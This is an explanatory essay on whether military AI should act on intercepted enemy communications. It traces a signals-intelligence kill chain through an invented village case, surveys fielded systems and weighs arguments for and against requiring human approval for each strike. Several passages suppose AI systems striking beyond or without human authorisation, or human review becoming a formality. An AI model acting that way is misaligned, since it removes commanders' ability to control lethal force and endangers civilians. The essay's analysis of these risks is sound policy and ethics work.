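# Should a military AI act on the enemy communications it intercepts?

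## How an intercepted signal becomes an attack

Signals intelligence is information that armed forces and intelligence services obtain by intercepting emissions. These include communications, such as speech, text and data, and emissions that carry no message, such as radar. For most of the history of military radio, people did the listening, and hours could pass between a transmission and a decision about it. Software now does a growing share of this work. It finds and sorts signals, transcribes and translates speech, and in some armed forces proposes targets. Several countries have also developed weapons that can find and hit a target without an operator. Engineers could connect the two, so that a system acts on the messages it intercepts. Officers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how far such a system may go before a person has to approve.

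In an invented case, an army patrol is crossing a bridge at night. A radio receiver on a surveillance drone overhead picks up an eleven-second transmission from a handset at the edge of a village two kilometres away. Software translates the speech into English as "They are on the bridge. Send it now" and flags it as an order to fire. It places the handset inside a circle 150 metres across that contains three houses and a line of trees. A loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it receives a target and then dives on it, can reach the area in four minutes. The speaker may be a soldier telling a mortar crew to shoot at the patrol, or a villager who has seen soldiers coming and wants a cousin to send the van so that the family can leave.

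### The chain, step by step

Military writers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. For intercepted communications, the chain begins with detection, in which a receiver sweeps a band of frequencies and registers energy that stands out from the background. The output, called an intercept, is the captured transmission with its technical data, such as time, frequency, location and any identifier that the device sends. This step assumes only that the energy came from one device, not from two at once or from a reflection.

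Next the system classifies the emitter, which is the device that sent the signal, not the person using it. Software compares the signal with stored examples and attaches a label. Jones-Bonbrest (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence improves Soldiers' electronic warfare user interface*, described a US Army prototype that helped soldiers tell "red" enemy emitters from "blue" friendly ones and "gray" noise by their technical characteristics and how they moved and behaved over time. For the village handset, the label might read "handheld radio, red". The software can infer the type of device from the signal, but it can infer that the device is the enemy's only if friendly forces and nearby civilians use something else, and villagers can buy the same handsets as soldiers. Assigning a signal to the wrong device, person, place or side is called misattribution.

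Geolocation then estimates where the emitter is. Two or more receivers each take a bearing, or one moving receiver takes several, and the system computes where the lines cross. The result is an area, because every bearing has a margin of error, though it may look like a point on a screen. The estimate assumes that all the bearings belong to the same transmission and that the handset has not moved.

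Transcription and translation turn the sound into text. *A New Era of Warfare* (2022), a blog post by the American software company Primer, describes how the company processed real intercepts from the early weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Primer took unencrypted Russian radio traffic from receivers that stream over the internet, removed the static, discarded recordings that contained music or speakers of other languages, and ran the rest through Russian speech recognition and then translation into English. Other models identified people, places and weapons and summarised conversations, and a "call-to-action" model found orders and time-stamped them. Primer acknowledged that the weapons model missed "Helis" as a word for helicopters and that the location model had not been trained on the map coordinates that artillery units read out over the radio. This step produces an English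 sentence, sometimes with a flag on it, and anyone who relies on that sentence assumes it matches what the speaker said. A misreading, which means getting the meaning of a correctly attributed message wrong, can happen at this step or the next.

An attack based on an intercepted signal depends on an inference about who is speaking and what the speaker intends. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, shows a heavily automated version of this inference. A phone's SIM card enters a site under surveillance, and a text message sent from it is machine-translated as "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Software uses telecoms records to match the SIM card to a 30-year-old man, then rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, based on his contacts, posts and movements.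 That score meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms. Airwars wrote the story as a warning. It shows how each step's output becomes the next step's input, but it is not evidence of how often such chains fail.

The village handset provides less evidence, because it has no registration or history, only a voice. To conclude from eleven seconds of speech that an enemy observer is directing fire at our patrol, a person or an AI has to assume five things that are not in the signal: that the speaker is a combatant, that "it" is a mortar round, that a crew able to shoot is listening, that "the bridge" is the one with the patrol on it, and that the handset is the speaker's own and not a relay for somebody kilometres away.

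Nominating a target means turning these results into an entry that a person can approve or reject, with a position, a description, a reason and often a proposed weapon. Software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide is called a decision-support system. The entry can hide how much doubt has built up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the label, the location, the wording, the speaker's identity and the intention are each right nine times in ten, given that everything before them is right. The chance that all five are right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, even though the officer's screen shows "intention: 90 per cent". The entry also assumes that hitting this position would help, but if there is a mortar, it is somewhere else and its crew has already heard the order.

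A person can approve an attack in two ways. Specific authorisation covers a particular attack on a particular target. Advance authorisation covers a class of targets, an area and a period, and the system chooses targets within those limits. Either kind may carry conditions, and anyone who gives it on the basis of the entry alone is assuming that the entry is right. Those who plan and approve attacks must also apply three rules of the law of war. *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), summarises them. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and on civilians only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the likely harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects.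 Precautions require constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the means that harm civilians least and holding back if that harm would clearly be excessive.

The munition then flies to a set of coordinates and explodes. The attack relies on the assumption that what was true at approval is still true four minutes later, but by then the person with the handset may have walked indoors.

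After the strike, a person or a program assesses the result. A radio receiver provides poor evidence for this, because it picks up the same silence whether the strike killed a mortar observer, killed a villager, or left alive a villager who has switched off the handset. The assessment can also inform the next strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that the Maven Smart System, the main American decision-support system for targeting, can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes.

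### What a system can do with an intercept

A strike is only one possible response to the handset. The actions below run roughly from the mildest to the gravest.

| Action | In the village | Reversible? | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | The recording goes into a database | Yes, by deletion, until someone uses it | People whose calls later count as grounds for suspicion |
| Alert a person | An analyst sees the text and the circle on a map | Yes; the analyst can dismiss it | Nobody directly, though false alarms draw attention from true ones |
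| Direct another sensor | The drone turns its camera on the trees and houses | Yes, apart from the time lost elsewhere | People under observation, and troops whom the camera no longer covers |
| Jam | Noise drowns the handset's frequency | Partly; the channel returns, the missed calls do not | Everyone who depends on that frequency, including civilians who need help |
| Transmit false messages | A synthetic voice tells the listener to wait | Rarely; nobody can undo what listeners have already done | Whoever believes the message, soldier or civilian |
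| Strike | The munition dives on the circle | No | Anyone in or near the circle |

The order is not strict. A false message that sends a column of cars down a mined road could kill more people than a small munition. Jamming a mortar observer looks mild, but jamming someone who is arranging the family's escape may leave the family in the village without the van.

Directing another sensor is special because it can corroborate the intercept, meaning confirm it through a source whose errors are independent. A camera might show a mortar, or a van with its doors open. Ukrainian forces do this, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Findings from intercepted Russian conversations appear on Delta, the military's shared digital map, and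 nearby drone crews fly over to check them. A second program that reads the same transcript would not corroborate the intercept, because it would inherit every error in the transcript.

American policy mainly distinguishes force that destroys from force that disrupts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and the superseded 2012 edition gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. A system that jams the village handset by itself could therefore reach the field through ordinary procurement, while one that bombs it by itself would normally need the senior review. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms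 or to systems that are not weapon systems. Software that stores intercepts, sends alerts, points cameras or nominates targets does most of the interpreting, but the directive covers it only if it forms part of a weapon.

### Three meanings of "without authorisation"

People who say that a machine acted without authorisation may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

They may mean that it acted under advance authorisation. For example, a commander may have authorised the system to strike, until dawn and inside a marked square of three kilometres, any handset whose user directs fire at the patrol. The commander approved that rule but not the strike on this particular handset. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. It calls a weapon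 semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. "Any handset whose user directs fire" is likewise a class of target, so the village system would be autonomous even though a commander signed the order. The department's directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to break off or request further input.

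In other cases nobody authorised an attack. For example, the army might have bought the village system to transcribe radio traffic, and a contractor might have linked its alerts to the munition's controls for a trial and forgotten to remove the link. The munition would then launch because the software allowed it to, although no commander had decided that it could. The remedy is technical separation and control over changes to the system, not the limits that a commander should write into an order.

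A system can also exceed the authorisation it was given. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. In the village, the equivalent would be a handset that falls silent while a similar one starts transmitting 400 metres away. The 2012 directive addressed one version of this problem by barring a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost communications. Just Security reported in 2026 that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the current directive, so the wording of these definitions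 may change.

The serious disagreement is about advance authorisation, since nobody argues that weapons should fire without approval or beyond the approval they have. But authorisation of any kind does not change the facts about the target. If a colonel specifically approves a strike on a house whose occupant was asking for a van, the strike is fully authorised and kills the same people as an unauthorised one would.

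### What is automated now

The evidence for automation varies in amount and quality along the chain, and for the first steps much of it comes from manufacturers. *In electronic warfare, AI could change the game*, published by the French defence company Thales, describes two tools. Com identifies communications signals and recommends countermeasures, while KIA cleans up intercepted audio, transcribes it and separates the speakers. Thales reports that operators in its own tests worked more effectively and tired less, but it gives no error rates and describes both tools as "currently being integrated" into its products. Frantz Loutrel, one of its directors, makes a distinction that is relevant to the village case. He says electronic warfare accepts some uncertainty because speed is critical, whereas signals intelligence seeks precise information without immediate urgency. A system that strikes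 on an intercept would be drawing the conclusions of signals intelligence at the speed of electronic warfare.

Automated transcription of enemy speech is in use in Ukraine, where the best-described system is Griselda. CSIS found that it transcribes intercepted Russian audio, analyses the meaning, identifies people and places, and passes the results to Delta. The company's founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimates that it reduces human labour by 99 per cent. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has developed a unique AI-based intelligence gathering system* cites a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, for the claim that information takes 28 seconds from entering the system to retrieval. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, a news report of April 2026, says that nobody has independently verified the makers' figures. Neither number measures accuracy, and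 a system that saves 99 per cent of the labour can still mistranslate. Konaev (2023), in *Use of AI and Autonomous Technologies in the War in Ukraine*, found it difficult to estimate whether AI was in use there at scale, and to what effect.

There is better evidence, at least for the United States, of AI combining intercepts with other data and nominating targets. Klare reports that in the war on Iran, which began in February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, electronic communications, satellite and drone imagery and other sources, then proposed which unit should strike and with which munitions. His source is Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who was speaking at a conference held by Palantir, the company that makes Maven. Because Stanley was describing his own department's practice, his account is better evidence that the capability exists than that it is reliable.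 By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, over 340 a day. Klare writes that officers supposedly reviewed every target, but that outside analysts worry such review may become a formality.

It is uncertain whether language-model agents already do this work. In these programs, a large language model plans a task, uses other tools, checks the results and repeats the cycle until it reaches a goal. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes how such an agent could compare a radio transcript with a patrol report and a drone's video feed, notice that they give different sizes for a convoy, and send another sensor to look without returning to the operator. She cites the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026, which announces agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but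 concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. Klare adds that Maven has run with Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024, and that the government has since barred Anthropic from military work. A language model has therefore been part of a targeting system, but this does not establish that it acted as the kind of agent Davidovic fears.

Monitoring after deployment is even patchier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in the field.

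Russia has probably used weapons in combat that choose and attack targets by themselves. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. This conclusion is based partly on Ukrainian analysis of captured V2Us, which found no components that would let an operator control them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a variant of another Russian drone, the Molniya, that searches for targets and attacks them using only a camera and an onboard computer. CSIS found that in Ukraine's forces, people still make the decision to attack.

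The Molniya variant picks its targets from images. It has no control antenna and does not transcribe speech. Some weapons do attack because of a signal, but they don't need to interpret what anyone meant. The Israeli Harpy, for example, has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. None of the systems described here launches a weapon based on the meaning of an intercepted message without a person in between. The village case goes a step beyond what is publicly known, though software that flags spoken orders and munitions that need no operator both already exist.

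## The case for leaving every attack to a person

One answer to the village case is to separate the software that flags orders from the munition that needs no operator. On this view, a system may listen, sort, translate and warn, but a person must approve each attack before it happens, and a general authorisation given in advance would not be enough. The munition could already be circling overhead, but it would not dive until an officer approved a strike on that handset.

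Not all of the organisations most often associated with this view would require a person to approve every attack. In May 2021 the ICRC asked states for new rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and ban those that apply force against persons. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, with restrictions on time, area and scale, no civilians nearby, and a supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off. A weapon that attacks enemy radars in an empty desert might be allowed under these rules without anyone approving the individual strike. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces typically use such weapons in this way already, against missiles, radars and warships.

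The village handset fails almost every one of these tests. The ICRC's definition covers weapons that respond to electromagnetic signals matching a general "target profile", and "any handset whose user directs fire" is such a profile. If the target is the speaker, the ban on attacking persons applies. If the army says it is aiming at the radio, the handset is at most a military object by use, like a civilian truck soldiers have borrowed for the day, and the ICRC would also rule out autonomous attacks on such objects. The ICRC's limits therefore lead to the strict rule for attacks based on intercepted speech.

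*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, reaches the same result in a different way. It proposes a treaty that would require "meaningful human control" over all use of force and ban systems that lack it or that target people. Such control includes operators who understand how the system works, the ability to intervene, and limits on where, when and against what the system operates.

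L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, an account of a meeting on the ICRC's ethical views, lists the main objections as loss of human agency, loss of human dignity and erosion of moral responsibility. Some of these objections are stronger than others when the evidence is an intercepted message.

### Judging the context

Whether a person is a lawful target depends on facts about that person at that moment. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants them for himself, he remains protected, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. A camera would record the same theft in either case, and an intercepted message such as "Send it now" is ambiguous in the same way.

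The next premise is that an autonomous weapon acts on a profile written beforehand, and that no profile can list every sign that a person is protected. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one preparing to fire. States also disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to negotiate. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, adds that in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. He argues that to recognise a legitimate target, a machine would have to understand what people are doing and why.

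The commander cannot make this judgement in advance either, because whoever switches the weapon on does not know who will trigger it, or when, or where. If the judgement is necessary and the machine cannot make it, a person has to make it when the attack is about to happen.

The premise about profiles is the most outdated. It describes a weapon that matches signatures, but a language model comparing a radio transcript with a patrol report works less rigidly. Sparrow, writing before such models existed, thought the necessary judgements would require something like human-level general intelligence. How well the models handle hostile radio traffic is a question of fact, which cannot be settled by defining the weapon as a signature matcher.

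The ICRC also objects to flexible systems if the user cannot understand, predict or explain what they will do. It calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". Designers therefore face a problem either way, since a simple profile misses the context and a system subtle enough to catch it may surprise its commander. A manufacturer might offer test results in place of explanations, since commanders already rely on soldiers' training and past conduct without being able to inspect their reasoning. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues, however, that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how such systems fail, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another.

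A more damaging objection is that a person's judgement adds nothing if the person has no more information than the system. The officer who must approve the village strike has the same English sentence and the same circle on the map as the system, and may not speak the language on the recording.

The officer can look for more evidence. She can ask a linguist to replay the recording, wait for the camera, remember that a neighbouring unit told the villagers to leave that evening, or decide that there is too much doubt to attack. But she can do these things only if she has the time and is free to refuse. Human Rights Watch accepts this. It says that the law presupposes decision-makers with adequate training, information, time and procedures, and that AI tools can undermine all of these. It also argues that an armed force that chooses a faster method cannot then use haste as an excuse for skipping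 precautions. That is a good reply to an army that is under no time pressure when it tracks handsets, but a weaker one for the patrol on the bridge, because if there really is a mortar crew, the enemy determines how much time the patrol has.

So the argument from context supports requiring a person's approval only if that person knows more than the screen shows and doesn't rush the decision. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers meet that standard in practice.

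### Dignity

The dignity argument would hold even for a system that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch says so outright in a passage of its 2025 report that Common Dreams quoted, though it thinks such a system extremely unlikely. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill him.
2. To respect it, whoever decides on the killing must be able to grasp what a life is worth, and to hold back because of it.
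3. Software can do neither. It turns the person into data and releases force when the data match.
4. Killing on a machine's inference therefore wrongs the victim, whether or not he was a lawful target.

Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings who warned about these weapons in 2013, described the third step when he wrote that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2024). *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, calls this process "digital dehumanisation". The coalition uses the term for reducing people to data that others then use to make decisions or take actions that harm them. In the villager's case, the system turns a voice into a sentence, labels the sentence, and uses the label as a reason to kill.

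The obvious objection is that ordinary war already looks like this. An artillery crew that fires at a grid reference knows nothing about the people there. Sparrow's version of the argument depends on a contrast between accepted weapons and autonomous weapons. He thinks autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the contrast is illusory. The village case strongly supports the reply, because the officer approves the strike after reading one line of translated text about a stranger whose face she never sees. For the people in the house, the strike is the same whether she or the AI makes the decision.

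A defender can answer that respect depends on whether anyone considered the victim at all, not on what the victim perceives. Heyns complained of too little "deliberate human choice", and an officer who stops to ask whether the speaker might be a villager has treated that life as something she needs a reason to take. This seems right, but an officer who confirms forty entries an hour has not asked the question either, so anyone who relies on this answer must condemn mechanical approval along with autonomous attack. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots are willing to do so, and want states to prevent life-and-death decisions from becoming automated in practice while a person nominally remains in the chain.

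The dignity objection may count against autonomous strikes and still be outweighed by other considerations. Philosophers call such an objection "pro tanto". Suppose that over a year autonomous strikes killed three villagers where strikes approved by officers would have killed ten. Anyone who rejected the autonomous system on grounds of dignity alone would have to explain why human regard justified seven more deaths. Sparrow concludes that the foundations of the case against autonomous weapons are weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban. He also grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

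### Who is to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the best-known argument about blame. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, not because of a malfunction, perhaps because it judges that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI made the decision.

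He starts from the premise that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He writes that killing enemies without such responsibility treats them like vermin. He also argues that their families are owed an answer about who killed them and why, and that the laws of war would lose their force if culprits could not be identified.

He then considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could choose wrong targets, in which case the risk passed to the buyer. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place,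 and Sparrow accepts that comparison for existing weapons. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he argues, the commander would be taking the blame for a choice that was not his. To hold the machine responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Later writers call the result a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares it to the use of child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but understand too little to be blamed themselves.

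The natural reply to Sparrow is that commanders remain responsible for what they deploy. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, argues that today's systems are still tools, and that the person who decided to use one may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. The ICRC goes further, holding that the decision to launch an attack always belongs to a human, who remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. Sparrow and the ICRC both support tight human control, but their positions conflict, because if the ICRC is right, Sparrow's responsibility gap does not exist.

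The reply works well for the village. A commander who authorises strikes until dawn on "any handset whose user directs fire", knowing that villagers carry the same handsets, has made a reckless decision, and others can blame him for that without pretending that he chose the house. The reply works less well when he tested the system, drew narrow limits and had no reason to expect the error. *Warfare* concedes that it may then seem unfair to hold him responsible for the machine's act. A senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the system does, which would tell the family who is responsible but not the reasons for the choice, which Sparrow thinks they are also owed.

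Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that there was ever a special problem. He rejects Sparrow's argument and a related one about machines that cannot act for the right reasons, and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally objectionable in principle. The dispute depends largely on whether software "chooses" in the sense that Sparrow's argument requires. A transcription program wired to a munition does not seem to. It converts sound to text and assigns the text a label, and the people who connected it to a weapon are easy to find.

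Sparrow's paper also gives a reason to doubt that human approval solves the problem. He accepts that approval avoids it for a time, though he expects the pace of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to remove people from the decision. But he describes a pilot who fires because an AI system has marked an aircraft as hostile, and he asks whether we can still blame the pilot if the marking was wrong. The officer who approves the village strike is in the same position, because the software supplied the enemy label and the translation that made approval look reasonable. If she could not have checked them, blaming her is no fairer than blaming the commander of an autonomous weapon.

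### Objecting only while systems are unreliable

Some people object to autonomous attacks because today's systems make too many mistakes, and would withdraw the objection if the systems became accurate enough. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took this view in its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

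In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that current frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the necessary guardrails do not exist (Amodei, 2026). He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital, and he supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Under his limits, Claude could therefore read enemy intercepts but could not go on to choose a target and fire on its own.

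According to Amodei, the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's offer to work together on research to make the systems more reliable. It threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the safeguards were in both the contract and the model, and that more than 100 Google employees had asked their company for similar ones.

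The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate "without human involvement", as Common Dreams reported. But Anthropic said that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The company was then excluded from military work.

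Both sides appeared to disclaim the same weapon and to disagree over whether the supplier or the law, as the Pentagon reads it, should set the limit. Parnell's phrase is loose, however, because a commander who signs an order covering every hostile handset until dawn is involved even though nobody approves the strike on the house. Amodei was at least not advertising his company's product when he called it unreliable, but he gave no error rates and no standard that a future system would have to meet.

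The conditional objection is hard to apply without such a standard, which would have to specify which errors count, how many are acceptable, whether the system is compared with a perfect one or with tired officers, and who does the measuring. The objection also differs from the ICRC's position. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech he gave as the organisation's president, Maurer presented the issue as a choice about the place of people in life-and-death decisions, and no reliability figure could settle that choice. The difference has little practical effect at present for an attack based on eleven seconds of speech, because someone who objects only to unreliable systems has every reason to object to this one.

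### Jamming and the milder actions

A rule about attacks does not settle what a system may do short of an attack. The ICRC's proposals concern weapons that "apply force", and it relies on the treaty definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". On a plain reading, radio noise is neither force nor violence, so a system that jammed the village handset on its own would not violate the proposals. But the ICRC acknowledges that experts disagree about what counts as an attack, and jamming that brought an aircraft down on a house would be hard to classify.

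Not all of the reasons behind the rule apply to jamming either. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. Context still matters, because a mistake cuts off the villager who is calling for a van, but it usually delays her by minutes rather than killing her. The dignity argument has little force when nobody is deciding that anyone should die. Stop Killer Robots defines digital dehumanisation broadly enough to include automatic jamming, but says that automated decisions based on people's data are not always a problem. Sparrow's condition concerns deaths, so it would matter only if jamming led to one, for example by blocking a call for an ambulance.

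The position therefore allows automatic jamming in most cases. But someone who holds it for the reasons above should still want a person to approve false messages, as well as jamming on frequencies that civilians use to call for help. A synthetic voice that sends a column of cars down a mined road applies no force, so it falls outside the definition. That is a poor reason to exempt it if a person ought to judge before others die.

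Target nominations are a harder problem for this position, which lets software nominate any number of targets provided that a person approves them. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition no longer think a person's approval is enough. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch joined the coalition's call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, to last until states have put safeguards in place. The moratorium would prohibit the village strike even if the officer approved it, because she would still be basing her decision on the software's translation and label.

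## The case for letting the system act within limits set in advance

Defenders of advance authorisation argue that a person can decide on an attack without approving each strike. For example, a commander might authorise strikes until dawn, within one map square, on any handset whose user is directing fire. The commander has then chosen what to attack, where and for how long. In their view, the system only finds the handsets that fit the commander's description, and it makes no more of a decision than a fuse does when it sets off a shell.

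Commanders already delegate decisions within limits set in advance. A captain who sends a platoon to hold a crossroads tells the soldiers whom they may shoot. He does not approve each shot, but relies on a sergeant to apply the order to people the captain will never see. Defenders add that software should be easier to rely on than a sergeant, because engineers can test it on thousands of recorded cases before arming it, and because it does not get tired or want revenge.

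The comparison holds only if the commander could foresee, when he signed the order, what kind of thing would meet the description, because only then has he decided about each particular strike. Each strike carries out his decision if nearly every match in that square on that night is a lawful target, but he has only taken a gamble if half the matches are villagers calling their relatives. The case for advance authorisation therefore depends on how reliably the description picks out lawful targets, and its defenders can point to a description that has worked for decades.

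### Weapons that home on radar

An anti-radiation weapon steers towards the source of a radar signal. A pilot usually fires the American HARM missile at a radar the aircraft has already detected, and the flight is short. The Israeli Harpy needs no known target. Its crew launches it from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there for hours, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of radar types, and dives on a radar that matches. Nobody approves the dive, but the crew chose the area and the types of radar beforehand, and the fuel sets the time limit.

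Few governments have objected to the Harpy picking its own targets. When the United States complained in 2004 about Israel's work on Harpies that China had bought, it was concerned about China having the weapon.

The description "enemy air-defence radar" works well partly because weather and airport radars mostly lack the frequencies and pulse patterns of a radar that guides missiles at aircraft. The radar's beam is also what allows the missile to hit the aircraft, so nobody has to work out what the radar operator meant. And the weapon follows the signal to the antenna, so its estimate of the antenna's location becomes more accurate as it gets closer.

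Anti-radar missiles still sometimes hit the wrong target. In March 2003 an American F-16 pilot in Iraq fired a HARM at an American Patriot air-defence battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. He could tell from the signal that the radar could guide missiles, but not whose it was. During the Kosovo war in 1999, a HARM meant for a Yugoslav radar flew into Bulgaria and hit a house on the edge of Sofia. A pilot chose to fire in both cases, so neither is evidence against autonomy in particular, but they show that errors happen even with one of the easiest kinds of emitter to recognise.

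The village handset has none of the radar's advantages as a target. Soldiers, farmers and taxi drivers can all buy one. Any threat lies in what the speaker means. The handset stops transmitting after eleven seconds, so the munition has no signal to follow and flies to a position somewhere in a circle 150 metres across.

The number of civilian users strongly affects how many of the software's flags are wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that the receiver logs 1,000 handset transmissions overnight and ten of them direct fire at the patrol. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one per cent of the other 990, so about ten of its 19 flags are wrong. Now suppose software with the same error rates detects 100 radars, 90 of which belong to the enemy's air defences. It flags 81 of the enemy's radars and, on average, 0.1 of the others, so only about one flag in 800 is wrong. An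 order that is sensible for radars would therefore be reckless for handsets.

A defender could narrow the class of targets until it resembles the radars. The order might cover only one type of encrypted military radio that no shop sells, in a strip of the front that civilians left months ago. The system would then need no translation, since it could identify the target from the waveform alone. That order is much easier to defend, although the law protects an army's medics, who carry the same radios as its riflemen. But the system would no longer act on what people said, which was what made the village system attractive.

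### Moving targets, jamming and people under fire

Soldiers have learned to keep transmissions short and to move afterwards, because an enemy can locate them by their signals. A person walking away from the handset's position at five kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in the four minutes the munition takes to arrive. Each minute an officer spends deciding adds about 80 metres.

These figures give only limited support for autonomy, because the observer can leave the circle before the munition arrives even if approval is instant. The minute an officer takes to approve a strike becomes the main delay only when the munition is already overhead and could hit within seconds. Armies are moving toward keeping munitions overhead, since drones that can stay above the front are cheap, but in the village case a faster munition would help more than quicker approval.

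Jamming provides a stronger reason. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the operator's radio link the critical weakness of today's drones and ground robots. If enemy jamming or a hill breaks the link, most of them crash or drift off course. Remote control also takes people. A Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone typically requires three to six, and drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. CSIS concludes that armies will need drones that can plan a route, navigate without satellite signals, find and identify a target, and choose how to hit it. It says nobody has yet fielded a drone with all these abilities, but it also calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous, so whether such drones are already in use depends largely on how strictly autonomy is defined.

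The jamming argument fits a munition that finds its target with its own sensors better than it fits the village system, where a surveillance drone picks up the signal, software translates it, and the munition receives coordinates from elsewhere. A link that can deliver coordinates can usually also deliver an officer's yes or no. The exception is when the officer is further back and the enemy has cut the separate link between them and the system. An army could deal with that by giving the decision to someone closer.

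Supervision is a middle course in which the munition starts its attack by itself and an officer can call it off during the four minutes of flight. The default is then crucial, because a munition that needs approval spares the house if the officer doesn't respond, while one that needs only the absence of a veto destroys it. Enemy jamming, a flat battery or a busy officer can each prevent a response.

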